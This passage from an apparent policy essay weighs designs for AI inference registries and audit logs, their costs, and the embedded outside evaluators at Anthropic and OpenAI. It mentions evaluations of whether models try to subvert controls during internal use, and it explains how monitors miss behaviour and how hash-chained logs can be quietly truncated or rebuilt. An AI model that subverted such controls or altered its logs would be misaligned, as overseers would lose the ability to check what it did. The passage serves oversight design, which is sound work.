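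Operator-run logs are the easiest to start. Reilly allows an organisation that uses an AI system to keep its own register, and trusts it to keep the register available but not to leave it unaltered. The organisation must therefore publish a signed checkpoint at least daily, and immediately after recording an incident or a suspension. An inference registry could use the same rule to stop operators from delaying a checkpoint when publishing one would be inconvenient.

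An industry body could spread the overhead across many companies and give them a common format. But its members would be rivals, and the log could show each of them how busy the others were. The members would also choose one another's auditors, and each would have a reason to keep the audits lenient.

The most developed proposal for a registry kept by a regulator would record AI models rather than their runs. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a confidential national database that governments would oversee directly, with little outsourcing. Developers would register their most capable models before release and check the entries twice a year. Developers who failed to comply would pay a share of their annual turnover, and other companies would have to confirm that a model was registered before using it.

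That last requirement would make customers do part of the regulator's work, much as browsers do for web certificates. An inference registry could also work this way, with customers checking receipts. But a regulator used to two updates a year would receive billions of entries a day, so it would do better to store the roots and leave the entries with operators. A central store of readable prompts would also tempt thieves and the government itself.

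An open network makes it hard for any one company or state to shut the log down, which could matter to users who trust neither. But fees would limit what operators record. At a hundredth of a cent per entry, the operator of the 200,000-chip fleet would pay about €1.7 million a day, so it would record batches instead. Node owners who earn a fee for each entry also have no reason to reject false ones. The network still has to pay someone separately to compare the entries with the models.

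Whoever can halt the log may gain more power than its designers intended. If banks and payment services reject any answer without a receipt, stopping the log also stops the AI service. An industry body could use this against a new competitor, and a government could shut down a company's service without going to court. Letting operators choose among several approved logs, each run by a different keeper, would reduce the danger.

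For a large operator, the best combination is probably witnesses and a regulator with a legal right to open entries. It gives outsiders a fixed record without letting them write to the log, and the operator can't refuse a lawful request. It works less well if the regulator's own government is under suspicion. A treaty would need witnesses from the rival states.

### Why somebody has to read the log

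Storing the registry would cost far less than paying people to review conversations. At the hard-drive prices in the earlier estimate for network taps, one copy of a year's plain entries for the whole fleet would cost about €55,000. Reviewing 3,000 conversations a day at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or a full day's work for about 31 reviewers.

An operator who expects nobody to read the log loses nothing by recording a forbidden run accurately. The Open Inference Market multiplies the penalty by the audit rate, so without audits even an enormous penalty deters no one. An unread log still preserves evidence that someone may need years later, but the evidence helps only if that person has a right to open the log, knows what to compare it with, and can act on the result.

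Other registers also depend on this. McKernon and colleagues cite the US programme for dangerous biological agents and toxins, in which inspectors check each organisation's disclosures and key staff undergo background checks. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to study how auditors use such records. They suggest field experiments to test whether people behave differently when an audit is available.

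Software can do the first review of the logs. Ojewale and colleagues expect continuous use to generate millions of records and want tools that flag anomalies and policy breaches. They also suggest logging each export of evidence so that a later reviewer can see who looked at what. A regulator could use this record to find logs that no one had opened for a year.

### Outside evaluators as readers

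The nearest practice to independent reading is the access AI companies gave outside evaluators in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team of six works in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

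EconoTimes' account doesn't mention inference logs, and it is unconfirmed whether METR can read records of customers' requests or of the staff's own use.

METR's first results under the new access show that a reader may be unable to share much of what it learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which findings depended on redacted evidence.

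A registry could make such redactions easier to check. METR could publish a commitment to each redacted item along with its report. If a court or regulator saw the material in a few years, it could confirm that this was the evidence METR had used. This matters because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI named four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Some of them will read records of inferences, but the terms made public so far concern training, testing and internal use:

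- METR can examine recorded runs from the training and evaluation of one model, along with the records of the systems that monitored it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of this as its largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Transluce can read a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
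- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether models try to subvert controls during internal use, and its first-stage access covers behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged.

Apollo's work comes closest to the review of internal use that Forethought recommends. But the flagged behaviour includes only what OpenAI's own monitors caught. To find what they missed, an assessor would also need a random sample of unflagged sessions, drawn from a log that OpenAI had locked beforehand.

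The transcripts have a similar weakness, because Transluce's published terms don't provide an outside record for checking that a set of transcripts is complete. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI declined. A witnessed root over each training run's transcripts would let Transluce check for later changes and draw its own sample, even though it works at OpenAI for only six weeks.

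OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Transluce writes that its own access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

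OpenAI has previewed a system for some business customers, whose data it doesn't retain. Software analyses their content for serious abuse without giving staff access, then discards the content and keeps only narrowly defined signals about what it found. A registry could hold a commitment to each signal, but an outside reader would have no text to read, so nobody could later check from OpenAI's records whether the software had judged the conversation correctly.

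Payment for the readers is also unsettled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government money would be better. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and chooses which proposed staff to admit.

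### When an ordinary audit trail is enough

Many organisations don't need a shared registry. Most investigations inside a bank or hospital start with a practical question, such as which version was live or who approved a change, and the people asking usually work for the organisation and want the true answer. An ordinary audit trail can also record approvals, which an inference registry lacks.

Ojewale and colleagues show that such a trail takes little work to add. Their open-source prototype attaches to common training and serving software and records hashes of requests and responses. A separate tool lets managers enter approvals and exceptions into the same log. A bank could require an approval to appear in the log before any new deployment. When several companies supply parts of a system, each can publish signed references to its own log while keeping the contents private.

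The strongest argument for stopping at an in-house trail is that courts and regulators can already demand records and punish companies that falsify them. A shared registry would add expense and reveal patterns of use, often to settle facts that nobody disputes. But Ojewale and colleagues don't claim that an in-house trail is always enough. They list outside timestamps and a ledger run by a neutral party as options, and warn that audit trails shift the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to the companies.

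Their prototype shows where an in-house trail fails. It links each record to the previous one by a hash, starting from a fixed public value. An auditor who replays the chain can detect an altered record if the bank hasn't recomputed the hashes from that point on. But the chain still passes if the bank deletes the newest 50 records, or changes an old record and rebuilds the whole chain. To detect either, the auditor would need a copy of the latest hash from before the change.

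Sending the log's root hash to two or three witnesses every hour would fix this at almost no cost, and the bank could keep everything else in-house. That is probably enough for the mortgage assistant. Fuller sharing is worthwhile when the people who control the log are under suspicion and no court can compel them to open it, as with rival governments. The leaders of an AI company are a harder case, because a court could order them to hand over records of how they used an unreleased model, but only if someone outside the company knew enough to ask.
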